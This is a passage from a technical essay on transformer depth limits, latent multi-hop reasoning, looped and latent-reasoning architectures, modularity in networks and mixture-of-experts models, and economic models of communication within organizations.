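For reachability, a shortage of processing steps could cause the same failures as a shortage of bandwidth. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a model that applies the same layers repeatedly and restricts attention so that information can cross only one link per pass. The model needed four passes to follow a path of four links, and with three its accuracy was no better than chance. An ordinary transformer can attend to any earlier position, so it isn't limited to one link per layer, but it still has to finish its search within a fixed number of layers.

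## Limited depth and one-way flow through the layers

A component in layer 30 of a transformer can read the output of layer 20, but not the reverse. By the time layer 30 has a result, layer 20 has finished at that token position, and the forward pass doesn't go back. Layer 30 therefore can't send back a request for a detail that layer 20 left out.

The same rule holds between positions. A head in layer 20 reads each earlier position's stream as it stood on entering layer 20, so it cannot read anything that higher layers wrote there.

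The glue company does not have this restriction. When the purchasing director hears that the glue fails on cold mornings, she can call the operator to ask how cold, then ask a second question that depends on the answer. Each exchange is slow, but they can have as many as they need.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Depth matters most when each step of a task depends on the result of the previous step. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and a text lists 1,000 swaps, each between two cups. Someone who follows the swaps in order needs 1,000 steps, far more than the 96 layers of GPT-3.

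A network could take a shortcut by combining each pair of neighboring swaps into a single rearrangement of the cups. It can do this for all 500 pairs at once, then combine the 500 results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and doubling the number of swaps adds only one more round.

The theory concerns what happens as the text grows without limit. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can do no more than a circuit of simple voting units with a fixed number of stages, though the circuit may have more units for a longer text. Such circuits can multiply and sort very long numbers and lists. Most complexity theorists believe that they can't always track the five cups however many times they are swapped, or always tell whether a path connects two points in a graph.

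These limits rule out a method that works at every length, but a model with 96 layers has more than enough for the ten rounds that 1,000 swaps require. Having enough layers doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the shortcut in training.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, estimates the longest chain of elementary operations that fits into one forward pass:

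depth ≈ layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

An elementary operation here combines two numbers into one. The formula contains logarithms because, as in the cups example, adding numbers in pairs takes few rounds. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions that reads 8,192 tokens, the formula gives 32 × (48 + 13 + 17), or 2,496 operations in a row. Doubling the length of the text adds only 32 operations. Redwood Research also found that the depth of models with downloadable weights has barely grown in recent years.

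Recalling a single fact takes many of these operations, so the number of facts a model can recall one after another is much smaller than the number of operations.

### A question with two steps

To complete the sentence "The birthplace of the performer of Imagine is", a model first has to retrieve the fact that John Lennon performed the song, and then the fact that he was born in Liverpool. Researchers call each step a hop.

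Earlier research suggests that a model stores a fact mostly in the MLPs of a few neighboring layers. If layers 8 to 10 link a song to Lennon and layers 14 to 16 link Lennon to Liverpool, the forward pass reaches the two facts in the right order. If the two facts are stored in the opposite order, Lennon's name becomes available only after the pass has left the layers that store his birthplace.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested six models for this problem with 82,020 two-hop questions. They discarded any question that a model could answer with part of it missing. To find out when a fact appeared, they copied the stream from one position and layer into a separate prompt that led the model to describe what the copied numbers represented.

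In LLaMA 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate answer (Lennon, in the example) first appeared at around layer 9 when the model answered correctly. Information from that position reached the end of the question at around layer 10, and the final answer appeared there between layers 13 and 14. These are averages over the cases where the method detected something, and it found the intermediate answer in only 46% of them.

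Biran and colleagues then tested questions that the models got wrong even though they could answer each half separately. They copied the stream from a later layer back to an earlier one and continued the pass from there, so that the layers in between could process it. Depending on the model and the position, this produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failures.

These percentages may be somewhat too high. A question counted as fixed if any combination of a later and an earlier layer worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 such combinations, so some fixes could be luck. The timing was also less consistent than the title suggests. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer appeared three layers later when the model failed than when it succeeded, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier.

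Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (first titled *The Two-Hop Curse*) so that no model could have memorized the answers. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", a fictional city. The training data contained 693 such chains and included the two-hop question and its answer for 450 of them. The other 243 served as the test.

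The models learned the individual facts and could usually combine them in writing, but all four did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately.

The order of the layers can't fully explain this failure. If training had placed the facts at random, about half the pairs would have been in the right order, and accuracy should have been around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts only into the lower layers and the second facts only into higher ones. Accuracy stayed close to chance. But models succeeded when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when they had already learned one of them. For example, after learning that Kevin's favorite programming language was Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favorite language.

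Later research attributes the failure to how the layers encode the facts. According to *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), this kind of training stores "Hay" as a word to output, but the second hop needs it as a person to look up. When the researchers stored facts in the second form, the model combined them more often than it combined its own knowledge. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that the lower layers formed the correct intermediate result, but the upper layers had mainly learned to turn it into output.

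A small change to the training data can help models combine facts they have only seen separately. In experiments with artificial facts, *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) added examples that mapped each intermediate name to itself, and the models then learned to combine the facts. Without these examples, therefore, the intermediate result reaches the later layers in a form they can't use.

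### Longer chains without written steps

Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested them on unrelated facts that they already knew, with questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A model that always guessed the most common answer would have scored below 5%. Some prompts also contained filler, in this case the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question:

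| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 9.7% on two-hop questions, and every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong. He thought it slightly less than 10% likely that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the model's scores.

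Filler tokens can't make the chain of steps longer, because layer 30's output at one filler token is available at the next only from layer 31 upward. The extra positions probably help by letting the model attempt the same lookups several times in parallel.

Other results from the same tests suggest that recalling facts in sequence is the difficult part. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two recalled numbers 89% of the time, which it can do by recalling both at once. When it also had to name the element with the resulting atomic number, on a slightly different mix of facts, its accuracy fell to 36%. Claude Opus 4.5 could follow three links perfectly, and four more than 75% of the time, when the prompt listed all the facts in tables and repeated them, so it evidently has enough layers for four steps. Attention can search a table at many different layers, but the model can recall a fact from its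 weights only at the layers that store it.

The ability also seems to need a lot of training. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of several sizes and asked them for a birth year that required first identifying another person. Only the transformers with eight billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50% accuracy, and most other models were close to guessing. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of the larger models' advantage.

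OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, compared it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 newly written questions. One group of questions led to a city, then to the inventor its airport is named after, then to the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and finally to the element with that atomic number. Some versions started further back:

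| Starting point | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

The test was informal, with 20 to 50 attempts per question, and a model might skip a hop if it strongly associates two of the names. Even so, the difference between the models is large. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as writing that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 rarely managed even two hops in Greenblatt's test, so most of the improvement probably came from better use of the layers rather than more layers.

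### How much of their depth models use

Older models left much of their depth unused. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' computation changed. Skipping a layer in the first half had a considerable effect. Skipping one in the second half changed the later layers little and barely affected later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top.

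The second half still mattered for the current token. When the researchers applied the model's output stage to the stream at each layer, the resulting predictions got steadily closer to the final ones from about the middle layer onward. These later layers were mostly adjusting the probabilities of the next token.

The measurements in *Hopping Too Late* are consistent with this. When LLaMA 3 70B, which also has 80 layers, answered a two-hop question correctly, the final answer first appeared at around layer 31. That left almost 50 layers, so a simple shortage of layers can't explain why such a model would fail at a third hop. More likely, the later layers don't store the facts it needs, or can't read the intermediate result.

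If models built long chains of results, they should use their later layers more on harder problems. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in questions with more hops or in harder mathematics problems. They also trained simple conversions between the streams of two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model had spread the same work over more layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found similar underuse in Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes, including versions trained to reason in writing.

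The conclusion has limits. Many of the tests used only 10 or 20 problems. Across 132 models with downloadable weights, deeper ones generally performed better, even after the researchers controlled for other differences in scale. Small transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic did use more layers for later steps, so the architecture allows this. GPT-6 Astra's results on four and five hops would also be hard to explain if it didn't build on intermediate results.

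Csordás and colleagues suggest that the stream's width may be an important bottleneck, because layers that work independently need all their information to be in the stream at once. The modest gains from widening the stream are some evidence against this.

### The route back through the text

When a model writes a token, that token enters the next forward pass at the first layer. In a standard transformer, this is the only route from the last layer back to the first. A model that writes "John Lennon" before it answers can use all its layers to look up his birthplace, including the layers before the one where it first identified him.

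The route is narrow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most

log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits

The raw size of a 7,168-number stream, 114,688 bits, is about 6,900 times as large.

Contrary to a common claim, a model keeps more than 16.6 bits from one token to the next. The software stores the keys and values from every earlier position at every layer, and the attention heads can still read them. After the model has written "Lennon", for example, a head in layer 30 can read what layers 1 to 29 worked out at earlier positions. The head's result is available only from layer 30 upward. Stored states can therefore reach later positions and higher layers, but information can return to lower layers only through the token.

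A token can also help the model find the stored states. Heads in the lower layers can match the word "Lennon" to earlier mentions of him, and higher layers can then collect what those positions contain. The operator's remark "it's the cold again" worked in much the same way.

Written reasoning lets components pass information back and forth, one round per token. Layer 30 can influence which token the model writes, layer 20 can process that token in the next pass, and the result can influence the following token.

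This limits how literally one can take the idea that shards negotiate. Within one forward pass, a component in a late layer can outweigh what an earlier one wrote, and the earlier one cannot respond. Offers and counteroffers would have to pass through the text. A compromise within a single pass would have to be one that training had already built into the weights.

Csordás and colleagues point out that turning a result into a token also removes small errors, much as a threshold does for features in superposition. Training can also correct each written step. A disadvantage is that models learn to write out the steps that people write out, and scientists, for example, rarely show their arithmetic in papers.

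### Designs with a wider route back

A looped transformer sends the stream through the same layers more than once. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a July 2026 model that Raschka describes, runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 steps in total. A result from layer 20 in the first pass can reach layer 5 in the second through the full stream instead of a single token. Another model, Ouro, runs 48 layers four times.

Reusing layers saves memory for weights but not for attention, because each round through the layers produces its own keys and values. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the keys and values between rounds, which halved the memory needed to store them but made the model worse. Adding a third round improved the model only slightly.

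Zeitoun, Torroba-Hennigen and Kim (2026), in *Hyperloop Transformers*, compared looped and ordinary models of equal depth. In their largest test, the looped models had four layers at the start, ten in the middle that ran three times, and four at the end, which makes 38 steps. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Average task accuracy |
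|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 38 layers | 2.02 billion | 8.60 | 52.8% |
| Looped | 0.99 billion | 8.68 | 53.3% |
| Looped, with hyper-connections between rounds | 0.99 billion | 8.49 | 54.6% |

A model evidently doesn't need separate weights for every layer. Because the models had equal depth, the comparison doesn't measure the value of additional steps. When Zeitoun and colleagues varied the number of rounds from two to six, each extra round helped less than the one before. The looped models' advantage over ordinary models may also shrink with more training. After eight times as much training, their smallest looped model with hyper-connections had a perplexity of 12.19, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 12.15.

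Additional rounds matter more in tasks that consist of successive steps. The model in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* needs one round per link in a path and was trained on paths of up to five links. With enough rounds, it was also perfect on paths of eight links, but at ten its accuracy dropped to chance even with more rounds.

Csordás and colleagues got mixed results with a small model that shares weights between its layers. They tested it on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training. When the models were trained to predict only the answers, it scored 63%, against 48% for a standard transformer. When they were trained to predict the questions too, the standard transformer scored higher, 41% to 36%.

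The magazine *The Information* reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, but Raschka considers it very likely. The chief scientist's remark about depth would also fit an ordinary model with up to twice as many layers as GPT-4.

Latent reasoning replaces some of the written tokens with vectors. In Coconut, a method from Meta, the model's final state at one step becomes the input to the first layer at the next, without being reduced to a token. The longest unbroken chain of operations therefore grows with every vector. In the 32-layer example above, 100 vector steps would allow about 250,000 operations in a row, compared with 2,496 between one written token and the next.

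Training such models takes a lot of compute because corrections have to pass back through all the vector steps. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found that ten steps made training take about ten times as much compute. The paper's method avoids this by training the intermediate states directly. It was more accurate than the other latent methods it was compared with and much faster than written reasoning. Giving Coconut more steps improved its results only modestly.

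Models don't necessarily use the vectors to work through a problem one step at a time. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, a model that produces six vectors before it answers. On two-hop problems, CODI formed the intermediate result in these vectors and combined it with the last input only when it produced the answer. On longer problems, the researchers changed one input at a time and then restored the vectors from the original run. This recovered some of the correct answers when the changed input came before the last one, more often if it was near the end, but none when it was the last. Even with 31 hops, CODI used this partial method instead of working out the intermediate results in order.

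## Modules that form during training

A standard transformer's design doesn't divide its heads and neurons into departments. Training could still produce modules, which are groups of components that exchange much more information with each other than with the rest of the network. Strong modules would be subunits, which would weaken the bandwidth objection's claim that nothing keeps the network's parts separate.

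### Measuring modularity

The standard measure of modularity is Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004. It compares the links inside each module with the number expected if chance decided which nodes were linked, with every node keeping the same number of links:

Q = sum over modules of [links inside / all links − (link ends inside / all link ends)²]

Take two triangles joined by a single link. This graph has seven links and therefore 14 link ends. Each triangle contains three links and seven link ends, so treating the triangles as modules gives

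Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

A poor division has a lower Q. Q is 0.12 if one module contains two corners of the first triangle and the other contains the remaining four nodes, and zero if the whole graph is one module.

Researchers usually use an algorithm to find the division with the highest Q. This search finds a division with a positive Q even in a random graph, so the value means little unless it is compared with the values for random graphs.

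### The cost of a connection

One explanation for why brains are modular is that nerve connections take material to build and energy to use, and long ones delay signals. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) tested this explanation by simulating the evolution of small networks. Each network received an eight-pixel image and had to report whether the left and right sides both contained an object. In some runs, only accuracy affected which networks reproduced, while in others short connections also helped.

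After 25,000 generations, the modularity score Q was 0.42 in networks evolved with a penalty on connections and 0.18 in networks evolved without it. The left and right inputs belonged to separate modules in 56% of the runs with the penalty and in none of the others. The penalty also made the networks more accurate. When Clune and colleagues changed the task to detecting an object on either side, networks that had evolved with the penalty typically adapted in three generations, compared with 65 for the others.

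Networks with perfect accuracy existed at every level of modularity, so selecting for accuracy alone would not favor the modular ones. Penalizing the number of connections had much the same effect as penalizing their length. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) found that penalizing connections also leads to hierarchy, with modules inside modules. Without the penalty, networks didn't become hierarchical even on hierarchical tasks.

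Connections in a company take up working time, since someone has to listen to every message. In an ordinary transformer, using a connection takes no extra memory or computation, because developers fix the number of weights before training and each weight takes the same resources whether or not the network uses it. Connecting distant layers takes no extra weights either, because a head in layer 40 reads layer 3's output with the same weights it uses for layer 39's. Many developers add a small penalty for large weights, which may discourage useless connections but doesn't depend on how far apart the components are.

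Modules could form for other reasons. A task may have parts that a network can solve separately, like the two sides of the image. The environment may also keep changing between tasks that share subproblems. Clune and colleagues describe this as the leading explanation in biology before their study. Language models face something similar, since a contract and a computer program require different knowledge but both contain lists and cross-references. Modules might also form because components that write in separate directions interfere less with one another.

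### Early studies of trained networks

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in networks that classify images. They divided each network into 12 groups of neurons and calculated what share of each group's connection weight led outside it. Before training, these shares added up to between 10.2 and 10.4 in their simplest networks, so on average about 86% of a group's connection weight led to other groups.

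Training usually lowered this figure. To check whether the arrangement of the weights mattered, the researchers shuffled them within each layer and divided the shuffled networks in the same way. The simplest networks were typically more modular than their shuffled versions if training had included dropout, which randomly switches off neurons, or pruning, which deletes weak connections. Six large networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection were reliably more modular than 99 out of 100 shuffled versions. Most medium-sized networks were no more modular than their shuffled versions.

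Filan and colleagues also tested whether separable tasks produce modules. They trained networks on images of two handwritten digits side by side. In one version the digits were the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the other the digits were chosen independently, and the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so it made sense to process the two halves separately. Networks trained on sums were more modular relative to their shuffled versions, but the share of connection weight leaving each group was no lower.

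An earlier study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that modularity differed greatly between datasets. Every network trained to recognize clothing was more modular than all 320 of its shuffled versions. Of the ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, only one was more modular than all its shuffled versions, and five were less modular than all of theirs. The study described its trained networks as still "rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

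### The communication map

None of these networks was a transformer. Wang's communication map uses only the weights of seven transformers to score every possible connection between their heads and neurons. The score is a coupling coefficient, C, which extends the composition score from pairs of heads to any pair of components. Each neuron has one read direction and one write direction, so for two neurons C is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between the first neuron's write direction and the second's read direction.

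If the two components' directions are randomly oriented to each other, C² averages exactly 1/d in a stream with d dimensions. For GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, this corresponds to a C of about 0.036. Wang also derived how much C² varies by chance, so each pair's distance from the chance level can be expressed in standard deviations.

In untrained models, only 2 to 3% of head pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance, and about as many were that far below. After training, 70 to 89% of head pairs were this far from chance, depending on the model. Many were below it, meaning that the later head reads less of the earlier head's output than it would if their directions were random. Wang calls these pairs avoidant. In GPT-2 small, the balance depended on which part of the later head was reading:

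| What the earlier head could influence | Pairs above chance | Pairs below chance |
|---|---|---|
| What the later head looks for (its query) | 61% | 27% |
| Which positions match (its keys) | 55% | 34% |
| What the later head copies (its values) | 25% | 65% |

In saved versions of Pythia-160m, a model with 160 million parameters, coupling appeared before avoidance. After 1,000 training steps, 73% of pairs were above chance for queries and 61% for keys, and none were below chance. Avoidance appeared between steps 1,000 and 4,000. For values, the share of avoidant pairs rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 63% at the end of training. The order was the same in the larger Pythia-2.8B.

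Interference might explain this order. Early in training, any connection that carries useful information helps. Once many components are writing, a head also benefits from ignoring output it doesn't need. Wang didn't test this explanation, and it is unclear why avoidance is most common for values.

### Five communities in GPT-2

Almost half of the head connections in GPT-2 small were significantly above chance, too many to reveal any groups. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same kind that spanned the same number of layers, and kept only the exceptional ones. This left 1,051 of 28,512 possible connections.

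An algorithm that searches for a high Q divided the connected heads into five communities, with 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 members. Each community extends over at least eight of the model's twelve layers, so it resembles a project team with people from the shop floor and head office more than a single floor of an office building. Many heads in the first two layers are broadcasters, whose output a large number of later heads can read.

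The community of 30 contains all five of the model's main induction heads. An induction head copies whatever followed the current token earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Anna Kowalski" and the name "Anna" appears again, the head raises the probability that "Kowalski" comes next.

Wang tested this community on sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Random tokens can't be predicted, but a model that copies can predict the repeat:

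copying gain = loss on the first block − loss on the repeat

For the intact model, the gain was 12.6 − 0.2 = 12.4 nats. Wang then replaced each of the 30 heads' outputs with its average, so the heads still wrote to the stream but their output no longer depended on the text. This removed 94.7% of the gain. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads, with the same number from each layer, typically removed 1.9% and never more than 4.9%.

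The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8% of the gain, and removing the other 25 while keeping those five destroyed 72.9% of it. The two figures total more than 100%, so the groups' contributions overlap. Removing the community also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, so it wasn't used only for copying.

Results for the other models varied. In this comparison, the random heads come only from outside the community and don't have to match it layer by layer:

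| Model | Heads in the community | Gain destroyed by removing it | Gain destroyed by removing as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 25 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 | 101.3% | 63.5% |

A figure above 100% means the repeat became harder to predict than the first block. GPT-Neo provides little evidence, since removing almost any heads damaged its copying. Pythia-2.8B provides stronger evidence, because it could still copy almost perfectly without 443 of the 581 heads outside the community. But that community contains 43% of all heads, which would be a very large share for one department in a human organization.

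The map shows which channels the weights permit, but those channels may carry little information. There is some evidence that neurons use them, since strongly connected pairs tended to be active on the same tokens, with a typical correlation of 0.31 compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang tested only the community whose function was already known, so it is unclear what the other four do. The largest model mapped has 6.9 billion parameters and the largest used in the removal tests has 2.8 billion, so both are far smaller than current models.

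### Experts that don't match subjects

Many current models have a division of labor built in. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the MLP in a layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to a few of them, often eight out of 128. The developers choose the number of experts, but training determines what each one does.

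Experts are more coherent than a random collection of features, but they are far from each handling one subject, such as medicine or law, as a department might. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) identified the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose a given expert, then sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 features in one group, and random sorting would spread them over 16 or 17. The average was 11.3 groups in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the smaller OLMoE.

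Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why unrelated subjects might share an expert. The first is that unrelated features are rarely active together, so one expert can handle both without interference. Similarly, a small office could put one clerk in charge of fire drills and pensions, since they seldom need attention at the same time. The second is that developers usually penalize uneven use of the experts. If each training batch contains only a few subjects, the router can reduce this penalty by spreading every subject over many experts.

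Interference may therefore make department-like modules less likely to form, because it favors separating features that are often active together. Organizations, by contrast, tend to put people who need to talk to one another in the same department.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, instead found narrow specialization among the experts in OLMoE and two other models. They had a language model describe each expert in one sentence, based on the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest. A second model could usually use this description to tell the expert's passages from those of others. One expert closed brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, and another completed the names of Iranian provinces and counties. The later experts' outputs were much more specialized when the researchers sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 narrow groups than when they used ten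 broad ones.

The two results are easier to reconcile if an expert has one prominent function and many smaller ones. The passages that produce an expert's largest outputs would show the prominent function, while the features that predict routing would also reflect the smaller ones. Neither study found that broad subjects such as medicine usually have their own experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) argue in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that routers don't create the experts' specialization. A router multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix, so tokens with similar streams go to similar experts. Deep in the network, even unrelated inputs activated nearly the same experts. An expert's specialty therefore results from what other components have written to the stream.

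Some experts seem to process all kinds of input. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, ran three models on exam questions from nine subject areas. In the layers they highlighted, between two and five experts received 30% to 70% of the routing weight, averaged over all subjects. When the researchers blocked these experts in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%. They didn't try blocking other experts for comparison, so part of the drop could come from disrupting any large share of a layer's computation. They recorded the routing at the last token of each question, which may be much the same in every subject.

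### Training a model to have departments

A department should be able to do most of its own work without the rest of the company. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, tested whether groups of experts could do the same. They trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 128 experts per layer, then kept only the most relevant experts for each subject in a set of exam questions. Scores fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left and by 15 with an eighth.

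The researchers trained a second model, EMO, on the same data but required all tokens in a document to use experts from a shared pool, which could differ between documents. Since most documents stay on one subject, this made the same experts more likely to be used together for that subject. EMO's score fell by only about one point when it ran with a quarter of its experts, and by about three with an eighth. With all its experts, it scored close to the ordinary model, though slightly lower on several tests.

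EMO's experts also specialized differently. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts they used, the ordinary model's groups consisted of categories such as prepositions and definite articles, while EMO's included subjects such as health and American politics. A model can therefore have departments organized by subject with little loss of ability, but ordinary training didn't produce them.

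### Streams with different objectives

All the parts of these models learned from essentially the same training objective, whereas departments often have different targets. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) gave parts of one network different objectives. They started from ModernBERT, a trained model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search, and used mHC to give it two or four parallel residual streams.

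The two objectives were to match a question with a document by shared words and to match them by meaning. In the specialized models, each objective used its own half of the streams at the end of the network, while in the comparison models both objectives used all the streams.

The streams in the specialized models stayed similar through most of the network and separated only in the last layers. In the four-stream version, the final cosine similarity was about 0.99 between streams with the same objective and 0.26 between streams with different ones. In the comparison models, all the streams remained very similar.

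Specialization also improved the search results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score across 13 collections rose from 0.441 to 0.453 with four streams. It rose as much when Agarwal and colleagues prevented the streams from mixing directly, so the benefit came from how the heads and MLPs read from and wrote to them. The two halves still exchanged information in the last layers, where they differed most, because the MLPs there read more from the word-matching streams and wrote more to the meaning-matching ones.

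The glue company could work similarly if it made two products in the same vats and separated them only at the packing line. But the experiment may exaggerate how much the objectives naturally share, because the streams began as identical copies of a trained model and were trained only briefly on the new objectives. The objectives were also closely related, so the results don't show what would happen with conflicting ones.

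### Are the modules nearly decomposable?

In Simon's nearly decomposable systems, the interactions between subunits are weak compared with those inside them. The heads of GPT-2 small don't fit this description well. Wang reports a Q of 0.283 for the five communities. If each community's share of the links is proportional to its number of heads, chance alone would put about 21% of the links inside communities. Adding Q to this gives

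0.21 + 0.28 = 0.49

About half of the links therefore cross between communities, compared with one in seven for the two triangles. Two heads in the same community are still almost four times as likely to be linked as two heads in different communities.

Even this may overstate how separate the communities are. By a standard approximation, the best division of a random graph with the same number of heads and links would also have a Q of about 0.28, and Wang doesn't report a comparison with random graphs. The removal tests are better evidence for the communities, as is the fact that the algorithm grouped the induction heads together in all ten runs.

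An attention head can read the exact direction in which a head from another community wrote several layers earlier, without a summary in between. This departs from another of Simon's expectations, that subunits would depend on one another only in an aggregate way, as head office did when it saw a plant's defect rate but nothing about the glue.

EMO's groups of experts come closer to Simon's description because they still work when most of the others are removed. In a preliminary test, the developers trained a group of 32 experts separately and put it back into the full model. The model improved but did not perform as well as the separate group, so the gains from separate training carried over in part. Each group still relied on the attention heads and on one expert that processed every token, so the experts were nearly decomposable but the whole model was not.

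### Skills and goals

Purchasing and sales departments differ in what their staff can do and in what their managers reward. The modules found so far in neural networks differ in the first way. For example, a module that copies repeated names is useful for writing both an honest summary and a forged invoice, and one that closes brackets is useful for writing any program that contains them.

To show that goals are divided among modules, researchers would have to change one module and see the model's goals change while its abilities stayed the same. The experiments described here measured copying, exam scores and search results. Agarwal and colleagues came closest by giving streams different objectives, but each objective had its own output. The model therefore never had to reconcile them in a single action, as it would with two shards that favored different next tokens.

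Conflicting goals can share modules. A shard that favors finishing quickly and one that favors checking the work could both depend on the same copying heads and experts. They might differ only in a few directions of the residual stream, a difference that a map of the connections between heads wouldn't show.

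## Whether better communication gives the parts common goals

Economists have built mathematical models of how communication affects organizations. In team theory, everyone has the same goal, but each person knows different things. In models of strategic communication, people also have their own goals and may mislead one another to achieve them. In both kinds of model, better communication changes people's behavior but leaves their goals the same, because the economists fix those goals in advance. The models therefore can't rule out that communication brings goals together.

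### Better channels and local knowledge

Dessein and Santos (2006), in *Adaptive Organizations*, modeled an organization that performs n tasks. Each task should suit local conditions, which only the worker in charge of it can observe, and also fit the other tasks. To illustrate the difficulty of doing both, they quote an account of camera design at Kodak. Several groups worked on different parts at the same time and made changes, often improvements, without telling the others. When the camera was supposed to go into production, the parts usually didn't fit together.

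Suppose a cold morning at the glue company calls for heating the glue d degrees more than usual. The operator heats it by a share x of that amount and tells the workers on the other tasks. Each of them understands the message with probability p, and anyone who doesn't understand it prepares for glue at the usual temperature. The expected loss from the operator's decision is

loss = f(1 − x)²d² + b(n − t)(1 − p)x²d²

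The first term is the harm from adapting too little, and f is the importance of adapting. The second term is the harm from surprising the other workers, and b is the importance of coordination. Each worker has t tasks, so n − t tasks belong to other people. The loss is smallest when

x = f / (f + b(n − t)(1 − p))

With 12 tasks, one task per worker, f = 3 and b = 1, the formula gives these values:

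| Communication quality (p) | Share of local information the worker acts on (x) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The operator can heat the glue as much as it needs if she can rely on the packers hearing about it. At p = 0.9, the loss is about a third of the loss at p = 0.

This result seems to conflict with the bandwidth objection, which is that narrow channels make subunits act on local information. In Dessein and Santos's model, narrow channels make workers ignore local information and stick to a common plan, as on an assembly line. The two ideas are compatible because the effect of narrow channels depends on b. If heating the glue makes no difference to anyone else, b is zero, and the operator adapts fully whether or not anyone hears from her. Poor channels should therefore lead people to act on local information when their tasks are separate, and to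 follow a common plan when their tasks are closely connected.

Better communication can also lead an organization to divide its work less finely. In one of Dessein and Santos's examples, improving a poor channel leads workers to adapt more, which causes more mismatches with tasks outside their control, so it becomes worthwhile to give each worker more tasks. Narrower jobs become the better choice again only when communication is nearly perfect.

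Everyone in the model maximizes the organization's profit. *The Demand for Coordination* (Dessein and Santos 2003), an earlier version of the paper, states that incentives play no role in the model. The share x can therefore rise from 0.21 to 0.73 without any change in goals. To an outside observer, twelve workers following one script might even look more united than twelve workers who each respond to different conditions. If wide channels let a network's parts respond to more of the context, its behavior would likewise become more capable and more varied. An observer could not tell from either change how many goals the network had.

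### When the sender wants something else

The standard model of strategic communication comes from a 1982 paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. In its simplest version, one person knows a number and another has to make a decision that depends on it.

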